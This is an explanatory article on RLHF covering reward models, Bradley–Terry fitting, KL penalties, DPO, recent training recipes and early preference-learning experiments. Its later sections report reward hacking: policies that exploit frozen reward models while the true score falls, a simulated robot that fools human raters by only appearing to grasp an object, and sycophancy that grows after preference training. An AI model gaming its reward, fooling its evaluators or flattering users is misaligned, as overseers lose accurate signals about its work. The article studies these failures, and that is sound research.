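# Turning scarce human judgment into training signal: reward models, AI feedback and AI judges

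## Why human judgments run out before model outputs do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's opinions of its outputs. People compare a small sample of these outputs and record which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then use it to score the millions of outputs that no person will read. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, reports that by 2023 RLHF was a key part of how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta trained their chatbots. In later variants, an AI model supplies some or all of the opinions.

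### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it tries. A language model, for example, writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine what it writes) to make the higher-scoring answers more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to show the model a perfect answer, but a person or a program has to score every attempt, and there are a great many attempts.

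For some tasks, a short program can score the model's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Software compared the model's final answer with the known one, or ran its code against prepared tests. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million outputs, and no person had to read any of them to produce a reward.

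Other tasks have no such program. A good summary is accurate, short and clear, and it keeps what matters to the person reading it. Nobody has a formula that weighs these qualities as a reader would, and crude substitutes fail. If the reward were the share of the source's important words that appear in the summary, a bare list of those words would score perfectly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about robots that clean tables or scramble eggs. An engineer can write a rule over the robot's sensor readings, but the robot may then satisfy the rule without doing what anyone wanted.

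People can recognize a good summary even if they could not have written it. Telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason the method works so well. When DeepSeek-AI trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it kept the rule-based checks for mathematics and code but used learned scores for general helpfulness.

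### The parts and their names

The model being trained is called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing what to do. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Training changes those probabilities.

A *comparison* is one verdict, from a person or an AI model, on which of two or more outputs for the same prompt is best. Developers usually count their label budgets in comparisons, where a label is any recorded verdict. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people prefer. But a single comparison carries little information. Lambert points out that the preferred output may still be incorrect or even bad, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

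A *reward model* is a model trained on comparisons to give any single output a numerical score. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to produce one number instead of predicting the next word. If the training has worked, the output a person would choose gets the higher score, even in pairs that nobody has rated. A *judge* is a language model prompted or trained to assess outputs, usually in words. Its verdict can serve as a label, a reward or a measure of how good a finished model is.

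Developers also keep a copy of the policy as it stood before training against the reward. This is the *reference policy*, and the usual measure of how far training has moved the policy away from it is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a given prompt, with $\pi(y)$ the trained policy's probability for output $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference policy's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

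Take a prompt with only two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The divergence is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368,$$

or about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Had training changed nothing, the result would be 0. Had it produced a policy that always answers A, the result would be ln 2, about 0.69. The figure climbs much higher when training favors outputs that used to be rare: if A had started at 1%, a policy that always answers A would stand ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its reference.

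The outputs that people compare often come from the reference policy, so the KL divergence roughly measures how far the policy has moved from the kind of text people have judged. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define the training problem as finding the policy with the highest average learned reward among those whose KL divergence from the reference is at most some budget K.

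A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-n*, the policy writes n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This selection changes how likely each output is, so best-of-n also has a KL divergence from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates it as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which holds when ties between outputs are negligible. The formula gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n in the paper. Beyond small n, each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so moving far from the reference policy this way takes a very large number of outputs.

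Work on the subject also distinguishes the *proxy reward*, the learned score that training pushes up, from the *gold reward*, the standard that the score is meant to predict. Aouad and colleagues note that with real people, nobody ever observes the gold reward directly, which makes it hard to study how far the two diverge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs of outputs and trained other reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then measure both rewards for any output. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a stage they call *overoptimization*.

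### An invented budget

In this invented but realistically sized example, a developer spends its $10,000 budget on 10,000 comparisons at one dollar each. The training run will produce 5 million outputs, each of which needs a score. The price is at the low end of Lambert's range for 2026, which is about a dollar or more for one piece of human preference data and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. The number of outputs is close to R1-Zero's.

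If people did all the scoring, 5 million outputs would take about 83,000 hours at a minute each, or a year's full-time work for some forty people. At a dollar each, the scores would cost $5 million. Training would also have to pause at every step while raters scored the latest outputs, because the next outputs depend on those scores. If the developer instead used the 10,000 verdicts directly as rewards, one per output, they would run out after about twenty steps of the size used to train R1-Zero, whose training took more than ten thousand steps.

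Now suppose that the developer fits a reward model to the 10,000 comparisons, which take about 167 hours to collect at a minute each. The reward model then scores all 5 million outputs, or 500 for every comparison. People in the field call this *amortizing* human judgment, because the developer pays for the labels once and spreads the cost over every later use of the reward model. How many outputs a given number of labels can cover is an empirical matter. In early experiments, Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of a system's interactions with its environment.

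*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation as it gets cheaper, above all search and learning, end up beating methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a subject. Reinforcement learning against a reward model fits this description only in part. More computation yields more outputs, more scores and larger models, but it doesn't yield more human labels.

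Lambert observes that the cost of human labor stays roughly constant while AI models become cheaper and better at assessing text. A label from a leading AI model already costs less than a cent, so developers are tempted to let AI models write the labels too, although it remains unclear whose judgment those labels contain.

### Three places where something gets lost

When a reward model produces 500 scores for every human label, errors in the labels spread to many more outputs. If the reward model in this hypothetical example scores 2% of outputs far too high, it overrates 100,000 outputs in one run, and training then makes outputs like them more common. To find the cause, a developer has to check three separate steps between what people want and what the policy ends up doing. The task of summarizing a long report can illustrate all three.

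The first loss occurs when the label a person gives differs from what they would want on reflection. A rater with only a minute might pick the more fluent of two summaries and miss that it gets a figure wrong, but choose the other if given an hour and the full report. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Collecting more labels of the same kind cannot correct a mistake that most raters make. The experiments that replace raters with a gold reward model cannot detect such a mistake either, because they treat that model's scores as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

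The second loss occurs when developers fit a model to the labels. Ten thousand comparisons are few relative to the many things a summary can get right or wrong, and many different scoring rules would agree with nearly all the comparisons. For example, if raters tended to choose the more informative summaries, and those tended to be longer, a reward model can reproduce most of the verdicts by rewarding length. The score then depends on the wrong feature, even if every label is sound. More comparisons help, particularly pairs in which the shorter summary is better.

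The third loss occurs because the trained policy produces different outputs from the ones people rated. In the invented run, the 10,000 comparisons cover at most 20,000 outputs, all from the reference policy. The 5 million outputs to be scored come from a policy that changes at every step toward whatever scores well. This mismatch between the outputs a reward model was fitted to and those it has to score is called *distribution shift*. Gao and colleagues use length to illustrate this step as well. Suppose that among the rated outputs, longer answers really were always better. The reward model's rule is then accurate for everything that anyone checked. But a policy rewarded for length will soon write answers longer than any in the rated set, and past some point the score keeps rising even though the extra length adds nothing. Gao and colleagues also report seeing this happen in other experiments,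 where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

Labels collected before the run cannot show where this third loss will occur, because the outputs in question do not yet exist. A developer can hold the policy close to the reference, within a KL budget, but this gives up part of the improvement that training could have brought. Alternatively, the developer can pay people to compare some of the new outputs during training, which uses more of the scarce human time.

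## Fitting a reward model to comparisons and training against it

Developers usually start by training a pretrained language model on good example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The resulting model is the reference policy and writes the outputs that people compare.

### From verdicts to scores

A rater says only which output is better, but the policy needs a number for every output. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

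$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The model predicts that 73% of verdicts will favor the higher-scoring output when the scores differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. The prediction never reaches 100%, however large the gap, which allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes.

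To fit the reward model, the developer shows it a pair whose winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ are known, and computes the *cross-entropy loss*. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the verdict the rater actually returned:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring output | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
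|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. A large gap gives a low loss when the rater agrees and a high loss when the rater doesn't. If 73 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.58 with a gap of 1, and 0.67 with a gap of 2, so training moves the gap toward about 1. Yes-or-no verdicts can therefore produce graded scores. In practice hardly any pair gets 100 verdicts, so the reward model has to combine what it learns from similar pairs.

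The loss contains only differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary, and adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the amount added can even differ between prompts without changing any predicted preference, as long as it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), for example, ran one reward model over several public sets of comparisons for *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. In a set of long chatbot answers, the losing answers scored 12.08 on average, while in an older set of short answers, the winning answers averaged −4.23. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these numbers, because the scores have no shared zero.

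Developers usually choose a zero by subtracting an average. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues shifted all scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A single shift makes the numbers easier to read and keeps them in a convenient range for reinforcement learning, but it can't make scores on different prompts comparable.

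### Choosing the question

A developer could instead ask people to rate each output from 1 to 5. Ratings can record that both outputs are bad, which a comparison can't, but people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average ratings ran from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme ratings (1 or 5) ran from 10% to 81%. Comparing pairs cancels out differences in harshness, because a harsh rater is harsh to both outputs. The annotators' individual rankings correlated more closely with the group's when they compared pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave ratings (0.71 to 0.87).

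Scoring outputs against a list of criteria can also fail to distinguish better outputs from worse ones. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators scored outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better and worse outputs got the same score on about three-quarters of the criterion-level comparisons.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI judges, argues that comparing responses side by side magnifies unimportant differences in tone or style. Comparisons can also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't match all three verdicts.

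For years, public datasets had either ratings or comparisons but not both for the same outputs, so researchers could not tell which kind of label trains a better reward model. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to outputs that already had ratings. The reward model its researchers trained on both kinds of label ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, in October 2024. Comparisons remain the common choice. Lambert describes interfaces where annotators also mark how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps, although developers often keep only the winner and loser for training.

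Ranking several outputs at once gets more out of each prompt a rater reads. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the predicted chance of that exact order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}\times\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^0} \approx 0.67\times 0.73 \approx 0.49.$$

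A developer can also split the ranking into pairs and use the ordinary loss on each. This keeps all the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) notes.

Other interfaces let people compare whole groups. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) arranged clips of a simulated robot's behavior in a tree by similarity, and users picked two groups to compare. Users recorded 86.7% more preferences than when they compared single pairs. The approach suits short videos because a person can take them in quickly, but long written answers would be harder to group this way.

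### The InstructGPT pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The reward model used 33,207 prompts. OpenAI customers submitted 26,584 of these, and the labelers wrote the rest. For each prompt, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst.

Ranking nine outputs gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs, and ranking four gives 6. The full dataset therefore held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties. The pairs from one ranking aren't independent, however. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, and 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them, so the 36 pairs carry about half the information that 36 independent comparisons could.

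Each of the nine outputs appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, learning the particular outputs instead of what made some better than others. Putting every pair from a prompt into the same training step solved the problem. It also saved computation, because the reward model processed each output only once per pass. Even so, a second pass made the model worse on prompts it hadn't seen.

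The reward model had 6 billion parameters and was built from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Starting from a pretrained model matters because there are far too few comparisons to teach a model to read. A pretrained model can already detect features of a text, so the comparisons only have to teach it which of them people like. Starting from plain GPT-3, the fine-tuned model or a version trained on public language tasks gave similar results. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but their training was less stable and they needed much more compute to run.

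For the last step, the researchers used 31,144 customer prompts without human labels. The policy generated 256,000 outputs in batches of 512, and the reward model scored each one. The researchers then used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far any one update can change the policy, to raise the probability of the high-scoring outputs.

Labelers had ranked between 133,000 and 299,000 outputs, so a single run scored about as many outputs as people had already read. This ratio is far below the 500 outputs per comparison in the invented budget. Most of the saving came from reusing the same reward model for every policy the team trained, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

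Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred outputs from the smallest InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, to outputs from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Paying for distance from the reference

InstructGPT's policy didn't train on the score alone. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, to limit overoptimization. The objective is the expected reward minus a penalty $\beta$ times the KL divergence:

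$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$\beta$ is the penalty, in points of reward, for each nat of divergence from the reference model. In InstructGPT, $\beta$ was 0.02. Turning an answer with a reference probability of 1% into a certainty takes 4.6 nats, which subtracts about 0.09 points at that setting. A gain of one point would offset the penalty for 50 nats.

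This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put $\pi^*$ into the objective, which then becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

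The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$.

In the earlier example of a prompt with two answers, suppose each has a reference probability of 50% and A scores one point more than B. With a penalty of 1, the best policy chooses A 73% of the time. Halving the penalty raises this to 88%. At InstructGPT's 0.02, the odds in favor of A are $e^{50}$ to 1, so the best policy almost never chooses B. The best policy under a weak penalty can thus be extreme, and the actual policy may stay moderate because training stops long before it reaches the optimum.

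The arbitrary zero doesn't affect the solution, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the terms in the formula by the same factor, which $Z(x)$ cancels. But nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every text the model could write. Developers instead approach the solution by repeatedly sampling outputs, subtracting $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from each one's score, and training on the result.

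### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the sum and the sampling. They solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Any policy can thus be read as the best response to some reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the rest into the cross-entropy loss gives

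$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Every quantity in this loss is a probability that the policy or its reference assigns to a text already in the dataset. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on this loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

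At the start the policy equals the reference, so every pair has a predicted preference of 50%. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1, and that training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The prediction rises only to 53%. To reach 73%, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to each token (a word or piece of a word) can add up to this, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If both outputs are 200 tokens long, it is enough to raise each token's probability by 2.5% in the winner and lower it by 2.5% in the loser.

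DPO's update gives more weight to pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or beat PPO in their experiments on summaries and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

With DPO, the developer gives up a scorer for new outputs. DPO learns only from pairs that someone has already judged, so it could not use the 31,144 unlabeled prompts in InstructGPT's last step. If the policy starts writing a kind of answer that appears in no pair, the loss does not evaluate it. The developer also has no ready-made reward model for best-of-n or for the next policy. A DPO policy implies a reward that can be computed for any text, but the standard method never computes it for new outputs. DPO can also overoptimize, even without a separate reward model. Chang and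 colleagues preferred reinforcement learning for Rufus-Air because it scores the policy's own current outputs.

### How recent open recipes arrange the steps

Open recipes from 2025 and 2026 combine these steps with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. DPO on preference pairs raised performance and gave RLVR a better starting point, whereas further fine-tuning on only the winning answers from those pairs lowered every benchmark result.

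Many of those pairs involved no human judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that 125,000 of them matched an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and always labelled the larger model's answer the winner. A GPT model judged another 125,000. The paper also found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that RLVR didn't undo this. The pairs labelled by model size contributed more to the increase than the pairs the GPT model judged.

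Other developers train against the learned reward last. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) applies RLHF after two stages of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and software engineering. Rufus-Air has eight training stages, and RLHF is the last. Chang and colleagues explain that a learned reward is the easiest kind of reward to exploit, so the policy should spend the least time training against it.

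The team bought no new human labels. They took 75,815 prompts from an old preference dataset, without training on its labels, and used a public 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model to score the policy's answers. The policy's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 39% to 53%. The reward model was unreliable at judging whether an answer met a complex set of instructions, so the team left prompts with such instructions out of this stage.

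InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, but *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in reward models, particularly smaller ones. NVIDIA therefore turned Ultra itself into a *generative reward model*, which reasons about two answers before scoring and ranking them. For its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA collected new preference data and had the reward model compare every answer to a prompt with the same answer from Google's Gemma 4, so that the scores share a reference point. NVIDIA then used RLHF to train a specialist chat model, and the final model learns from this specialist and several others.

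*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the single-number reward model with the policy itself, which judges outputs against written criteria. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek's researchers write that this takes only a small set of human annotations.

Even the KL penalty has become optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) trained the model without one on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded answers, and the share of software problems it solved on one benchmark rose from 86.9% to 92.1%. The case for a penalty is weaker when a program grades the code by running it, because the grade doesn't depend on how closely the answer resembles those that people once rated.

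## The first systems trained from sparse human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

Researchers had trained programs on human judgments for years before anyone combined the idea with deep neural networks. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER fitted a reward function to a person's feedback, but only on tasks programs can learn quickly. In 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues trained programs on preferences between whole runs of behavior, and Aaron Wilson and colleagues used preferences between clips. Both groups relied on hand-coded features, and Wilson's group simulated the human answers. In some other experiments, the policy learned only while a person was giving it feedback. Christiano and colleagues point out that this can't work for Atari video games, which take a policy thousands of hours of play to learn.

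### Two-second clips of robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained policies on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. They blacked out the score on the screen and hid the signals that mark a robot's fall or a player's death, because a policy could learn a good deal about its task from those signals alone.

A person watched two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, declared a tie or answered that they couldn't tell. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Contractors gave most of the labels. They read a short description of the task, and those who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds to answer on average.

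The reward model assigned a number to each moment of play, and a clip's score was the sum of those numbers. Three processes ran at the same time:

- The policy played, and learned from the reward model's current scores.
- The system cut pairs of clips from that play and sent them to a person.
- The reward model trained on the verdicts that had come in, and its new parameters went straight into scoring the policy.

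The reward model was an average of three models, each fitted to a different random resample of the labels. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability $p$ that a person will prefer the first clip, the adjusted prediction is $0.9p + 0.05$. This always stays between 5% and 95%, so a mistaken answer on an obvious pair adds at most $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, to the loss. Under the plain formula, the same mistake would add about 10 if the scores were 10 points apart, and a few such mistakes could distort the reward model.

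People gave labels quickly at first and more slowly later. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons showed an untrained policy. In Atari, the first 500 comparisons did, and the labeling rate then fell roughly in proportion to $5/(5+T)$, where $T$ is the number of frames played, in millions. The rate had halved by 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth by 45 million. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early and left some labels for situations that only a better player reaches. The Atari reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on new kinds of play carried enough weight.

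### What a few hours of labels could teach

With 700 human labels per task, the policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. This evidence is limited because Christiano and colleagues ran each task only once with human labels, and one of them labeled two of the tasks. They also tested *synthetic labels*, which a program produced by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit for behavior that usually leads to success.

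Human labels sometimes beat synthetic ones for a similar reason. Contractors comparing clips of a robot called Ant had instructions to prefer those in which it stood upright, and this was more useful than the small bonus for staying upright in the original reward.

Results in Atari were mixed. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human labels per game, and on most games these worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or approach training on the true score. In Space Invaders and Breakout, the policies improved a lot but never matched training on the true score. With human labels, the policy never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, a policy that explores at random hardly ever passes another car, so it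 learns little from the true score. People rewarded any progress toward passing, and the same algorithm did better when trained on their labels than on the score.

The method is most useful for behavior that nobody knows how to score. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg. With about 1,300, a policy learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show that outsiders could have taught the behaviors as quickly.

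According to a footnote in the paper, one Atari run took about a day on a rented machine, which cost roughly $25, and five thousand labels took about five hours, or $36 of labor at the US minimum wage. Since computing already cost nearly as much as labor, Christiano and colleagues concluded that using fewer labels would gain little. But their labels cost less than a cent each because anyone can judge two seconds of Pong almost instantly. Lambert's 2026 price of a dollar or more per comparison is over a hundred times higher.

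Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still used the same robot simulator and tried to reduce the number of labels needed. They replaced the choice between two clips with a graded preference from 0 to 1, and trained a regression model on early preferences to predict some of the later ones. This cut the number of preferences needed by up to 30% with little loss of reward. But a program calculated all the "human" preferences from the true reward, and real people are less consistent.

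### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues also retrained their policies with one component removed, using synthetic labels. The most damaging change was to collect all the labels at the start. These are now called *offline* labels, while *online* labels are collected during training, on the current policy's outputs. In Pong, offline labels sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score them, leading to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

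An untrained Pong player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so early clips probably show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model fitted to them can learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good, and may still predict nearly every early label correctly. The policy had moved into play that the labels didn't cover, which is a case of distribution shift.

The method for choosing questions was less successful. In some tasks, asking about the pairs on which the three reward models disagreed most led to worse performance than asking about random pairs. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation and write that a system would ideally ask the question whose answer is expected to be most informative. They left this to later work.

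Other tests supported the choice of short clips and comparisons. In the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to reach the same results. Each longer clip gave more information, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in a clip, and beyond that point the time they took grew in proportion to its length. The researchers therefore looked for the shortest clips in this range. They also tried fitting the reward model to each clip's exact total reward instead of to comparisons. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely. In Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

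New labels don't help if the person giving them is fooled. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips rewarded this. The reward model may have predicted their labels perfectly, but the labels were wrong. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This kind of fix works when the trick is known and the scene is simple. Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, acknowledged in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

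### Demonstrations, and a reward model left frozen

A policy that starts from random play may never reach the interesting parts of a game, leaving people only dull clips to compare. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also noted that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. They combined comparisons with recordings of an expert game tester. The policy first learned to imitate the expert, then trained against a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons per game. Most of the labels were synthetic, which made it practical to run many experiments, and contractors supplied labels for some additional runs.

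Policies trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare.

Ibarz and colleagues also produced some labels automatically, by pairing clips of the policy's early play with clips of the expert and marking the expert's clip as the winner. This helped in the three games that are hardest to explore. It hurt in Breakout, because the expert had never used the game's best strategy, tunneling through the wall to bounce the ball around behind it. Years later, the developers of Olmo 3 took a similar shortcut by always marking the larger model's answer as the winner. Such labels need no human comparisons,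 but they are wrong whenever the assumed winner is actually worse.

In the paper's most important experiment, Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model could be reused. They froze reward models from their most successful runs and trained new policies against them from scratch. This did not work significantly better than the original training in any game, even though the reward model was good from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the true game score collapsed. The new policies had learned to repeat behavior that the reward model overrated. Exploiting an error in the reward like this, instead of doing what the designers wanted, is called *reward hacking*.

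This result goes further than the endless Pong rallies because the Pong reward model had seen only poor play, whereas these reward models had trained on labels from the whole of a successful run. They were accurate for the behavior that one policy had passed through as it learned, but a second policy, trained from scratch, learned differently and found errors that the first had never reached. In the original runs, when a policy began to exploit an error, that behavior soon filled the clips, the labels marked it down, and the reward model changed. Scores still dropped temporarily at times, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they had frozen the feedback.

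The runs with human labels had a different problem. In most games human labels worked about as well as synthetic ones, but in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge they were clearly worse. Random labeling errors (between 5% and 10% of labels) explain part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge. The rest came from annotators trying to be helpful. In Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball over scoring points, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the true score does not, and the policy became passive. Rewarding partial progress in the same way had helped in Enduro in 2017. Whether it helps seems to depend on whether a policy can collect the partial reward without ever finishing the task.

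### From games to sentences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method from games to text. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and trained one copy as the policy and another as the reward model. Labelers from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, saw a text with four possible continuations or summaries and chose the best.

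A policy that starts out fluent can lose that fluency during training. When the researchers trained a policy to write positive text without a KL penalty, it produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily." The penalty prevented this and also defined part of the task, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

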